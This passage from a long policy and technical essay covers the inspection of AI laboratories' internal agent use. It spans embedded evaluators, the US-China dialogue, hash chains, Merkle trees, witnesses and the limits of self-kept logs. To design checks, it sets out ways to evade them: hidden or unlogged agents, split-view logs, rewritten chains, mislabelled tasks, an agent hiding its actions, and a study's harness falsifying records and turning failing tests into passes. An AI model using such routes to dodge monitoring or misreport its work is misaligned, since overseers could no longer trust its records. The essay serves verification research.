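This is close to an on-site inspection by a private domestic inspector with the right to request more access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators on lower tiers get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of the three tiers, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

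Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. METR can see more because the company trusts it not to share such information. A Chinese inspector would want many of the same figures, but would be there to report them to Beijing.

The terms were contentious even between a company and an evaluator it had chosen. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of its research, which suggests that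 this overlap is large.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. With 30,000 agents running at once, there are 5,000 for each METR employee. METR can assess risk without reading every session, but an inspector enforcing a cap on research agents would need a reliable count of all of them.

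OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, UA.News reports. METR has also investigated records of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but is vaguer about access. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The controls should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways, so an auditor might well read agents' activity records to assess them. But the auditor does not have to count agents or add up the compute they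 use for research.

The Accord is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors might therefore examine quite different records and both do what the Accord asks.

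CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. They have committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Some signatories may therefore not yet have had an auditor in early December.

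Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, carry out its own evaluations without being invited, and fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading answers. It has sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the answers will be the companies' own declarations. Still, these powers are the nearest thing to foreign inspection now in force, since both companies are American.

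The Commission has leverage over companies that want to sell in the European market. It has less leverage over internal deployment, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. It is doubtful how far they cover a model used only inside a laboratory in California. China has even less of this kind of leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models there.

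California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are again declarations by the developers, and they cover their conclusions about risk but not the records behind them.

The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. These powers apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, so they may not cover a model a laboratory keeps for its own research. In a separate framework, a national standards committee lists self-improving models as a risk and asks developers to validate safety during training, but this is only guidance. No current rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing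 role inside a Chinese laboratory during development. If Washington offered Beijing the access METR has in exchange for the same access in China, Beijing would first have to create such a role.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

No such exchange is under discussion. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' accounts of their September agreement. In both accounts, the purpose of the new talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Washington calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

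In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government would learn from comparing test methods how many agents the other's laboratories are running. Because the exchange concerns testing before release, it also would not cover a laboratory that never releases a model.

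Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump's position is unclear. He said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", a description that would fit an international inspectorate for AI laboratories.

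Even the incident channel that the two governments agreed on at the same time needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Log inspections would require similar preparation, but for ordinary days when a company has no incident to report.

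### Would existing logs make inspection easy?

AI Frontiers is right that laboratories already have most of the equipment inspectors would need. A laboratory that monitors its agents and searches its own records can let inspectors search those records too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, and by mid-October METR's staff had hardware, desks and access to internal systems.

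But METR's access came quickly for reasons that would not apply to a foreign inspector. Anthropic chose METR and had worked with it on several reviews over the previous year. A Chinese official would have no such history with the company, and the company could not choose someone else. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can also count as an export, so the US government might have to change its rules before Chinese inspectors could read some of the code.

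Foreign inspectors would also lack a domestic regulator's legal powers if a laboratory refused them a record. They could complain to the host government, which may have ordered the refusal, or report to their own government, which could protest, leave the agreement or retaliate. AI Frontiers relies on retaliation, saying that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage. This gives the host a reason to allow access, but it does not help an inspector decide whether the laboratory's records are true.

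Scher suggests ways to give inspectors more power. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve search warrants. Another model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any party may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. But no state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how a host with something to hide would respond.

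Even with goodwill between the two governments, read-only access has another weakness, because the laboratory administers the systems that the inspector reads. It decides which code repositories, message channels and job queues the inspector's account can open, and the inspector cannot ask for a record without some reason to think it exists. AI Frontiers' comparison with a chief information security officer does not fit here, because that officer can normally count on the company's help in looking for employees who may be deceiving it, while the inspector has to allow for deception by the company itself. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents to search its data for violations, but the company under suspicion would then control the search. The alternative AI Frontiers offers, using outside AI systems that the inspectors trust, is clearly better.

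Still, whole-laboratory inspection would make lying much harder than a log alone would. A laboratory that shows only its log can hide 4,500 agents by leaving them out. If inspectors can also read messages and code, walk through the datacentre and question staff, then to hide the agents the laboratory has to account for the chips they used, keep their results out of the shared code and discuss them somewhere other than the company's chat program. Everyone who works with the results has to tell the same false story. AI Frontiers' case is strong for a company acting alone, which would find this difficult to keep up for months, especially if its own government was investigating.

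A government that helped with the deception could avoid most of this trouble by putting the secret project in another building, with its own chips, power supply and carefully chosen staff. Inspectors could then read accurate records at the official laboratory without learning of the project. AI Frontiers' answer is chip accounting, which does not depend on the laboratory's logs.

Automation would make the deception even easier. According to Baker and colleagues, the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Until now, a large secret research programme has needed many accomplices, but if agents do most of the work, a few loyal engineers may be enough to run it. Scher notes that once AI systems can carry out the research, a covert project needs only compute. An intelligence recursion would then leave inspectors with fewer people to question than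 any other project, so they would have to rely more on records of what the agents did.

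## How cryptographic commitments expose later changes

An inspector who reads a laboratory's log in June needs to know whether the entries for March are the ones the laboratory wrote in March. The laboratory owns the disks and can edit them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) explains that no cryptographic method can stop it from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase what it has written, or a paper printout. But in March the laboratory can give the inspector a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about the entries and lets the inspector detect any later edit to them.

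### Hashes, commitments and salts

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover data from its SHA-256 hash alone, or to find a collision, which is two different pieces of data with the same hash. The best general method for finding a SHA-256 collision needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Confidence in SHA-256 rests on years of failed attacks, not on a proof, and researchers found a collision in SHA-1, an older function, in 2017.

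A laboratory makes a commitment by giving the inspector a value computed from a record. Later it opens the commitment by revealing the record, and the inspector repeats the computation to see whether the values match. The commitment is binding if the laboratory cannot open it to a different record, and hiding if the inspector learns nothing about the record before the opening. A bare hash is binding, because the laboratory would have to find two records with the same hash to open it to a different one, but it often isn't hiding.

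Suppose the laboratory has 5,000 agent instances on AI research and commits to that number by sending the inspector the hash of "5000". If the inspector knows that the count is below one million, it can hash every number from 0 to 999,999 until one matches, which takes a laptop about a second. Adding the date and the model's name to the record makes little difference, since the inspector can guess those too. Adding a token total with a thousand plausible values brings the number of combinations to a billion, which still takes only minutes to check. Beshane (2026), who built a prototype log for automated decisions about AI requests, also warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashes bind data but do not keep a field secret if it has few possible values.

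The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the laboratory joins to the record before hashing. If r is a 32-byte salt, m the record and ‖ means "joined to", the commitment is

C = H(r ‖ m)

The inspector would now have to try 2²⁵⁶ possible salts to test the guess "5000". The laboratory opens the commitment by revealing both r and m.

Every record needs a new salt. If the laboratory used one salt all month, opening one day's count would reveal the salt, and the inspector could then guess the other days' counts. The salt must also have a fixed length. Otherwise, a laboratory that had committed to 5,000 with a salt ending in "1" could later claim that the "1" belonged to the record and that the count was 15,000.

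### Hash chains

A log contains millions of entries, and separate commitments to each would be awkward to keep and would not fix their order. A hash chain links them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write it as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the i-th entry and Cᵢ the value of the chain after that entry. Each value depends on the one before it, so a change to entry 3 changes C₃, C₄ and everything after them. Someone who holds only C₁₀₀₀ can therefore check all thousand entries.

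The owner of a chain can still rebuild it after changing an entry. A laboratory that wants its March entry to show 500 agents instead of 5,000 can edit the entry in May, recompute every later value, and present a chain with no visible fault. Beshane's prototype took 97 milliseconds to hash and sign 100,000 records on an Apple M4 Pro processor, and at that rate a billion would take about 16 minutes. In *aiAuthZ*, which describes a gateway that decides which actions an agent may take, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges that his own chained log has this limit. If someone with enough access rewrites the whole database, others can detect it only if the latest value of the chain is also kept elsewhere.

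So the laboratory has to deposit the latest value with someone it does not control. If the inspector has held C₁₀₀₀ since March, the rewritten chain will not reproduce it. The laboratory should also sign the value. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The laboratory therefore cannot deny making the deposit, and the inspector cannot invent one.

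In *Agent Flight Recorder*, which describes a log for agents that use tools, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested which changes a chain alone can expose. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry, because no later value depended on it.

Chains are also slow to check. To show that one entry leads to the deposited value, the laboratory has to send a hash for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this means an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes, in a log of 80 million events.

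### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs, so that the laboratory can prove one entry with a handful of them. For eight entries it looks like this:

```
                    R8
             /              \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
      h12     h34        h56     h78
     /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
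```

The bottom row holds the salted hashes of the eight entries. Each value above is the hash of the two below it, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34). The top value, R8, is the root, which depends on every entry. The inspector needs to keep only the root. In practice, the software puts one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

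An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the inspector holds R8 and asks to see entry 3. The laboratory sends the entry, its salt, and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The inspector computes h3 from the entry and salt, then h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), then h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), and finally H(h1234 ‖ h5678). If the result equals R8, entry 3 is the one the laboratory committed to. The proof consists of three hashes, or 96 bytes, and reveals nothing about what the other seven entries contain.

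A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose it had six entries at two o'clock and eight at three, and the inspector received a root each time. The earlier root was R6 = H(h1234 ‖ h56). The laboratory now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The inspector uses h1234 and h56 to recompute R6, then all three to recompute R8 = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)). If both results match the roots received earlier, the first six entries have not changed. If the laboratory had altered entry 3 between two and three o'clock, R6 would depend on the old h1234 and R8 on a new one, so no single value of h1234 could reproduce both roots.

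Without a check for continuity between snapshots, an inspector could hold many valid roots that describe unrelated logs. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, a 2026 paper on agents that work for different organisations, likewise defines a signed root as a commitment to only one snapshot and treats continuity as a separate check.

Inclusion proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. A tree with 26 levels holds about 67 million entries (2²⁶), and one with 27 levels holds about 134 million. A log of 80 million entries therefore needs 27 levels, and an inclusion proof needs one 32-byte hash per level, or 864 bytes in total.

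Crosby and Wallach report a larger figure, an average of 3,100 bytes for a random entry in a log of that size. Their proofs lead to the newest entry as well as the requested one, so they can contain up to 54 nodes, each with a 20-byte SHA-1 hash and 20 bytes of labels for searching. The nodes take up at most 2,160 bytes, and the entry itself and the file format presumably account for the rest. The proof is still about 250,000 times smaller than the 800-megabyte chain. On their 2009 hardware, the logger could produce 32 such proofs per second for entries scattered across the log, so an inspector who drew 200 random entries would have waited about six seconds.

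Crosby and Wallach also let each node carry a summary of the entries below it, which is included in the node's hash. If entries can be flagged as AI research, a node is flagged whenever any entry below it is. The laboratory can then answer a request for all flagged entries and prove that it left out none that the log contains. Summaries can also be combined in other ways, such as by taking the maximum. Addition should work too, and the root would then carry the total number of tokens for the month. But if an entry is mislabeled, the summaries above it can be wrong too, and an inspector would find the mistake only by opening that entry.

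Commitments expose changes only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the laboratory knows the inspector will never check a particular root, it can safely tamper with everything that only this root protects. The inspector doesn't have to check every root, but the laboratory must not be able to predict which ones the inspector will skip.

### Expiring keys and timestamps

Schneier and Kelsey were concerned with a different danger, an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. Their machine attaches to each entry a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute. It changes the key after every entry by the rule

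Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The logging machine uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry. It then hashes that key with a fixed label to make the next key, and immediately erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only A₁₀₀₁, the key for the next entry. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys and forge tags for the first thousand entries. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security. A trusted machine elsewhere has a copy of the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

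Cryptographic commitments do not protect entries written after an intruder captures the machine, because the intruder can make it write anything. Kelsey repeated this caveat years later, writing that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Travis H. (2006) quoted the message in the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*.

Expiring keys are worth having for a laboratory, because the intruder might be one of its own agents trying to hide what it did. They offer a foreign inspector much less. A laboratory that runs the logging machine can copy each key before the software erases it, then rewrite old entries with valid tags. Only values that someone outside the laboratory already holds protect the inspector against this.

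The keys that sign roots also need replacing from time to time, and a laboratory could exploit a confusing list of old and new keys. *Janus* (2026), which describes a log for agents built on language models, handles this by recording each key change in the log, in a section signed with the previous key. The auditor then needs only one starting key.

A deposit proves little if its date is in doubt, and the laboratory controls its own clocks. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which receives only a hash of the data, adds the current time and signs the two together. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) uses one in *NovaFabric*, a system for recording agent runs, so that the date does not depend on the clocks of the machines involved. The authority's signature proves that the data existed by that time, but not when the recorded event took place.

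*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this kind of time-stamping to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991, and Crosby and Wallach suggest printing the latest root in a newspaper. An inspector who records when each root arrives already has a timestamp, but the host may dispute it. If the host government is helping the laboratory deceive inspectors, a timestamping authority on its territory is no more reliable than the laboratory's own clock, so the parties might use one authority in each country.

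### Different versions for different readers

Even with regular deposits, a laboratory could keep two logs, showing its domestic auditor one with 5,000 research agents and the foreign inspector one with 500. It could extend both every hour with valid consistency proofs, so neither reader could detect this "split view" by checking only their own log. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of the forked logs. The testers detected all of them once they compared the forks with roots published elsewhere.

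Readers can detect a split view by comparing the roots they have received. If the laboratory has signed two different roots for a log of the same length, the pair is evidence that anyone can check, because both signatures require the laboratory's key. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass roots to one another, a practice called gossip, or that the logger publish each root where everyone can see it.

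The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. A browser confirms that it has reached the right website by checking the site's certificate, which comes from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to vouch for websites. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate that lets an impostor pose as the site. *VCT* (2026), on verifiable records of chatbot conversations, describes the remedy as a public log that allows only additions, where browsers, site owners and independent monitors can check that a certificate is present and that later roots extend earlier ones. Nordberg (2014) noted in the mailing-list post *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which applies the same design to agents' actions, reports that the system now protects billions of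 certificates.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that Certificate Transparency's specification identifies the split-view attack but leaves the defence to a separate gossip mechanism. His own system uses witnesses, independent parties who each sign the log's roots. If a reader requires several witnesses' signatures, the laboratory can show that reader a false version only if the witnesses collude or it deceives them too. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the same defence to hardware benchmarks, states the same condition. Under a treaty, it would make sense to have a witness from each side and one from a third country, since a witness that takes orders from the host government would add no protection.

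A website owner who reads the public certificate log can spot a certificate it did not request. Outsiders could not check an internal deployment log this way, because its entries would be secret and they could not recognise a wrong one even if they saw it. A laboratory could still publish the log's roots, which reveal nothing about properly salted entries.

### What the 2026 systems for agent logs add

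The recent systems' designers mostly say they introduce no new cryptography. Their contribution is to work out what a log of agents' actions should contain and when the software should write it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had read, which version of the code was running, and which other agent requested the action. The last item would let an inspector trace helper agents back to the agent that started them. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models and it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns.

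If an agent acts before the software saves the log entry, a crash in between leaves the action unrecorded. Beshane shows that every design must either wait for the disk or accept this risk. In his prototype, each signed receipt records whether the entry had reached the disk. *Janus* sets a stricter order, in which the software adds a decision to the log before releasing the action it permits. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, numbers the entries on each channel it watches, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap in the numbering.

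The measured costs are small:

| System | Typical time per event | Events per second | Storage or proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for plain logging | not reported | 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane), without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | about 27,000 | not reported |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, waiting for the disk | 16 ms | about 240 | not reported |
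| PunkGo (Zhang) | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | about 400 | 448-byte proof at 10,000 entries |

Anthropic examined a billion or more agent decisions from August, or about 370 per second. Logging each one at the Flight Recorder's entry size would add roughly 512 gigabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary disk. One copy of RuntimeGuard-AI would keep up easily if it did not wait for entries to be written to disk, but would fall behind if it did. Beshane found that adding processor threads does not help, because a single lock keeps the entries in order. The laboratory would have to run several logs in parallel and combine their roots.

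The designers tested these prototypes on single machines, mostly with artificial workloads. Collecting records from many machines may be harder than hashing them. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili had 314 machines in ten regions send records to a central service, the service lost none, but it handled only about 62 requests per second, and 1% of requests took nearly 27 seconds or longer. He attributes the limit to how the service queued its work, which suggests that better engineering would raise the limit. Even so, overhead is not a good reason for a laboratory to refuse to keep such a log.

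These systems differ more in where they deposit their roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. They argue that a signing key, a transparency log or a timestamping authority requires the parties to agree beforehand on whose service to trust. They estimate that a thousand deposits on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30, so hourly deposits would cost less than $2 a month. But they concede that when two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Two governments with an inspection treaty would be in that position, though they might still want the blockchain as a backup in case one left the treaty and disowned the records.

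### A design for hourly commitments

A laboratory and an inspector could combine these parts as follows.

1. Before the log starts, both sides agree on a hash function, the laboratory's public key and the exact format of an entry. The format has to be exact because the same facts in a different order would give a different hash.
2. The laboratory's software writes an entry when a session starts, another every hour while it runs and a last one when it ends. Without the hourly entries, a session that ran for a week could stay uncommitted until it finished. Each entry gets a number and a new 32-byte salt.
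3. On the hour, the software adds the salted hashes to a single growing Merkle tree. The laboratory signs a statement of the time, the number of entries so far, the new root and the inspector's previous receipt, and sends it with a consistency proof. It does this even if nothing ran, so that a quiet hour looks different from a missing statement.
4. The inspector checks the signature and the proof, then returns a signed receipt with the time. The laboratory also sends a salted hash of the statement to the witnesses, and the inspector confirms that they received the same one.
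5. During an inspection, the inspector chooses entry numbers at random. For each, the laboratory supplies the entry, its salt and an inclusion proof.

With 30,000 agents running and sessions averaging one hour, the log grows by about 90,000 entries an hour, or nearly 800 million a year. A tree of that size has 30 levels, so an inclusion proof takes 960 bytes. A year of hourly statements with their consistency proofs would take roughly 13 megabytes.

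The statements do reveal the number of entries, and if that number triples in a month, it suggests that agent use has tripled. The inspector needs the number to check the proofs, but the witnesses don't, so they receive only a salted hash.

The one-hour interval is a compromise. Until the inspector receives a root that covers the latest entries, the laboratory can change them undetected. Sending a root every minute would shorten that period and require few extra resources, but any brief network fault would look like a missed deadline.

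The guarantees depend on nobody finding a hash collision or stealing a signing key, and on the inspector keeping the statements and carrying out the checks. They cover only entries that reached the log, whether or not those entries are true. Within those limits, the design proves that:

- the laboratory had fixed the content and order of every entry covered by a statement by the time on the inspector's receipt;
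- an entry that the laboratory opens later is exactly the one it committed to under that number;
- the laboratory has not changed, removed, inserted or reordered any of the entries covered by an earlier statement, if the later root passes the consistency check;
- the laboratory has lost or is withholding an entry if it cannot open a number within the declared total;
- the inspector and the witnesses received the same statement for each hour in which their hashes match;
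- the laboratory's key signed every statement, so the laboratory can disown one only by claiming that somebody else had the key.

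## Why an unaltered log can still be false or incomplete

Suppose three agents at a laboratory work on a future model on 3 March. The logging software records the first session correctly. It records the second as customer support, because somebody has set it to label all of one team's work that way. The third agent runs on a cluster without the logging software, so its session is not recorded. The laboratory commits to the two entries on the hour. In June the inspector opens both and finds every hash and signature correct.

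This log has integrity because its entries are the ones the laboratory committed to in March. It lacks accuracy at entry because the second entry is false, and it lacks completeness because the third session is missing. As a result, the inspector counts one research session when there were three.

To test the log's integrity, an inspector can use a hash received in March to check whether the entries it covers have changed since. To test accuracy, the inspector has to compare an entry with the event it describes, and to test completeness, compare all the relevant events with all the entries. Both comparisons require some knowledge of the events themselves, which a hash of the entries can't provide. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that financial auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). An auditor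 can test occurrence by choosing a payment in the books and looking for it in the bank's records. To test completeness, the auditor starts with a payment in the bank's records and looks for it in the books.

### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao proves that an inspector who reads only the inspected party's log can never properly conclude that the party complied. The paper deals with companies' claims about their agents, such as that a person approves every external email, but the proof applies equally to a treaty. Take the earlier example of a rule that a named person must approve any training run an agent starts on more than 1,000 chips. The laboratory claims that it kept to this rule throughout March. The proof starts from four premises:

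1. The inspected party writes and signs its own log. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
2. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through its own system, and the inspected party cannot alter or forge those records.
3. A "world" is one possible history of March, including the records people made of it, that fits the first two premises.
4. The inspector applies a fixed decision rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts on the claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

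In one scenario, agents at a laboratory start two large training runs in March, both approved. In a second scenario, they also start a third, unapproved run, which the laboratory leaves out of its log. The log entries are the same in both scenarios, so the hashes, roots and signatures can be too. A sound rule that uses only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both on the claim that every run was approved. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be false in the second scenario and "contradicted" would be false in the first.

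Better cryptography would not reveal the omitted third run. Even if the laboratory deposits a root with the inspector every hour, the run affects none of the roots. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the run never received a number and so leaves no gap. Zhao concludes that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot justify a verdict of "supported" if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record that the inspector reads.

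A training run on 1,000 chips uses a lot of electricity, so an inspector with an electricity record kept by someone other than the laboratory might be able to tell if the run was left out of the log. A few dozen unlogged agents running on chips that would have been busy anyway might make no measurable difference to electricity use.

The first premise favors the inspector, because a real laboratory could also invent entries, such as imaginary office work to explain why its chips were busy. Allowing for invented entries makes it no easier to show that the laboratory complied.

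### Proving a breach and proving compliance

An inspector can often prove a breach from an incomplete log. If a treaty bans agent work by undeclared models, one authentic entry showing such a model at work proves a violation, whatever else the laboratory left out. With a cap of 15,000 research agents, genuine entries that add up to 16,000 prove a breach, because missing entries could only raise the total. For the same reason, a total of 10,500 doesn't prove compliance. If the cap were a share of all agents, even a logged share above the limit wouldn't prove a breach, because unlogged office agents could bring the true share below it.

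One log entry is not enough to show a breach that consists of something missing, such as an approval. In Zhao's example, a firm requires a person to approve each file that an agent emails to outsiders, and a separate authorization server records the approvals. The mail gateway's log shows that the agent sent a file, and the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server has no matching approval. The missing approval contradicts the firm's claim of compliance only if the server's records are complete. In a variant, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed.

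A laboratory could exploit this by losing records instead of forging them. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation, but treaty negotiators could settle this in advance by making the loss of an approval record a breach in itself.

In another variant, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the email gateway recorded four. The extra email doesn't prove a violation, because a person may have sent it from the same account. An outside record therefore has to identify who took an action as well as show that it happened.

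Zhao constructed these cases for teaching and has not tested the method on real records. The "independent" writers in the example are a mail gateway and an authorization server run by other teams at the same firm. They are independent enough when the suspect is an agent or the team that runs it. But when a foreign inspector is examining the company itself, both systems belong to the inspected party, so the two-worlds argument applies to their records as well.

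### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 false records and an outside log flagged all of them. The experiment is from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and usually writes the record of what the agent did.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, and made the harness falsify that record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness computed the chain over the false record, so the chain verified every time. A separate process outside the harness logged all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records in both directions and detected the falsification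 in all 28 runs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or a rewrite.

Neither score is surprising. The chain's failure follows from what a chain does, and the outside log had an easy job because the researchers knew in advance what was false. Dai and colleagues themselves call this the easiest of their tests. The harder ones, in which they altered genuine records from several harnesses, say more about how an outside log would perform in practice:

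| Test | False or altered records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | not measured |
| Unseen records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after the researchers added exemptions |
| New runs with another company's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because harnesses never send the final tool output of a run back to the model, so the log of model traffic does not contain it. A treaty inspector would need to find and settle such exceptions before any real dispute, because exceptions added afterwards would look like excuses.

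Reading a record more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record. Dai and colleagues showed AI models 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one at a time, and asked whether somebody had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, with three voting on each record, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

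The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one company's model were missing calls, though they looked complete.

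In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false results as the record, but the log of programs showed the failures in all 11 runs where tests had failed. An outside recorder has to observe what an agent's tools do, as well as the messages between the model and its software.

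The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. Their most important limit for an inspector is the assumption that whoever runs the outside log is honest. Dai and colleagues checked this for one set of runs by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the outside log exactly. In internal deployment, however, the laboratory is the model provider, runs the harness, and would normally run the outside log, so all three copies would come from the party being inspected.

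### Four ways a valid log can mislead

The second of Zhao's worlds involves unlogged use. An engineer can do this without a secret building, by loading a copy of a model onto a research cluster and running it with a private script that bypasses the logging software. Use can also go unlogged without bad intent, as SWE-agent's missing calls show. In either case the hourly statements keep arriving, and an hour of heavy unlogged use looks the same as an hour with little use.

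A mislabelled task has an entry in the log, but the commitment preserves the label whether or not it is correct. An inspector who draws the entry can ask for the agent's instructions and output, and may find that a task labelled "customer support" was work on a training program. But Brömme (2026), who proposes a design for anchoring agents' records on a blockchain in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that a compromised logging system can suppress the real exchange and commit to a harmless substitute. The inspector would then find text that fits the false label.

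A Merkle tree that carries subtotals would expose a total that doesn't match its entries. But if the software records three million tokens when the agent used thirty million, the tree won't expose the error, because the subtotals will still add up. The total can also be wrong because entries are missing, even if all the recorded ones are accurate.

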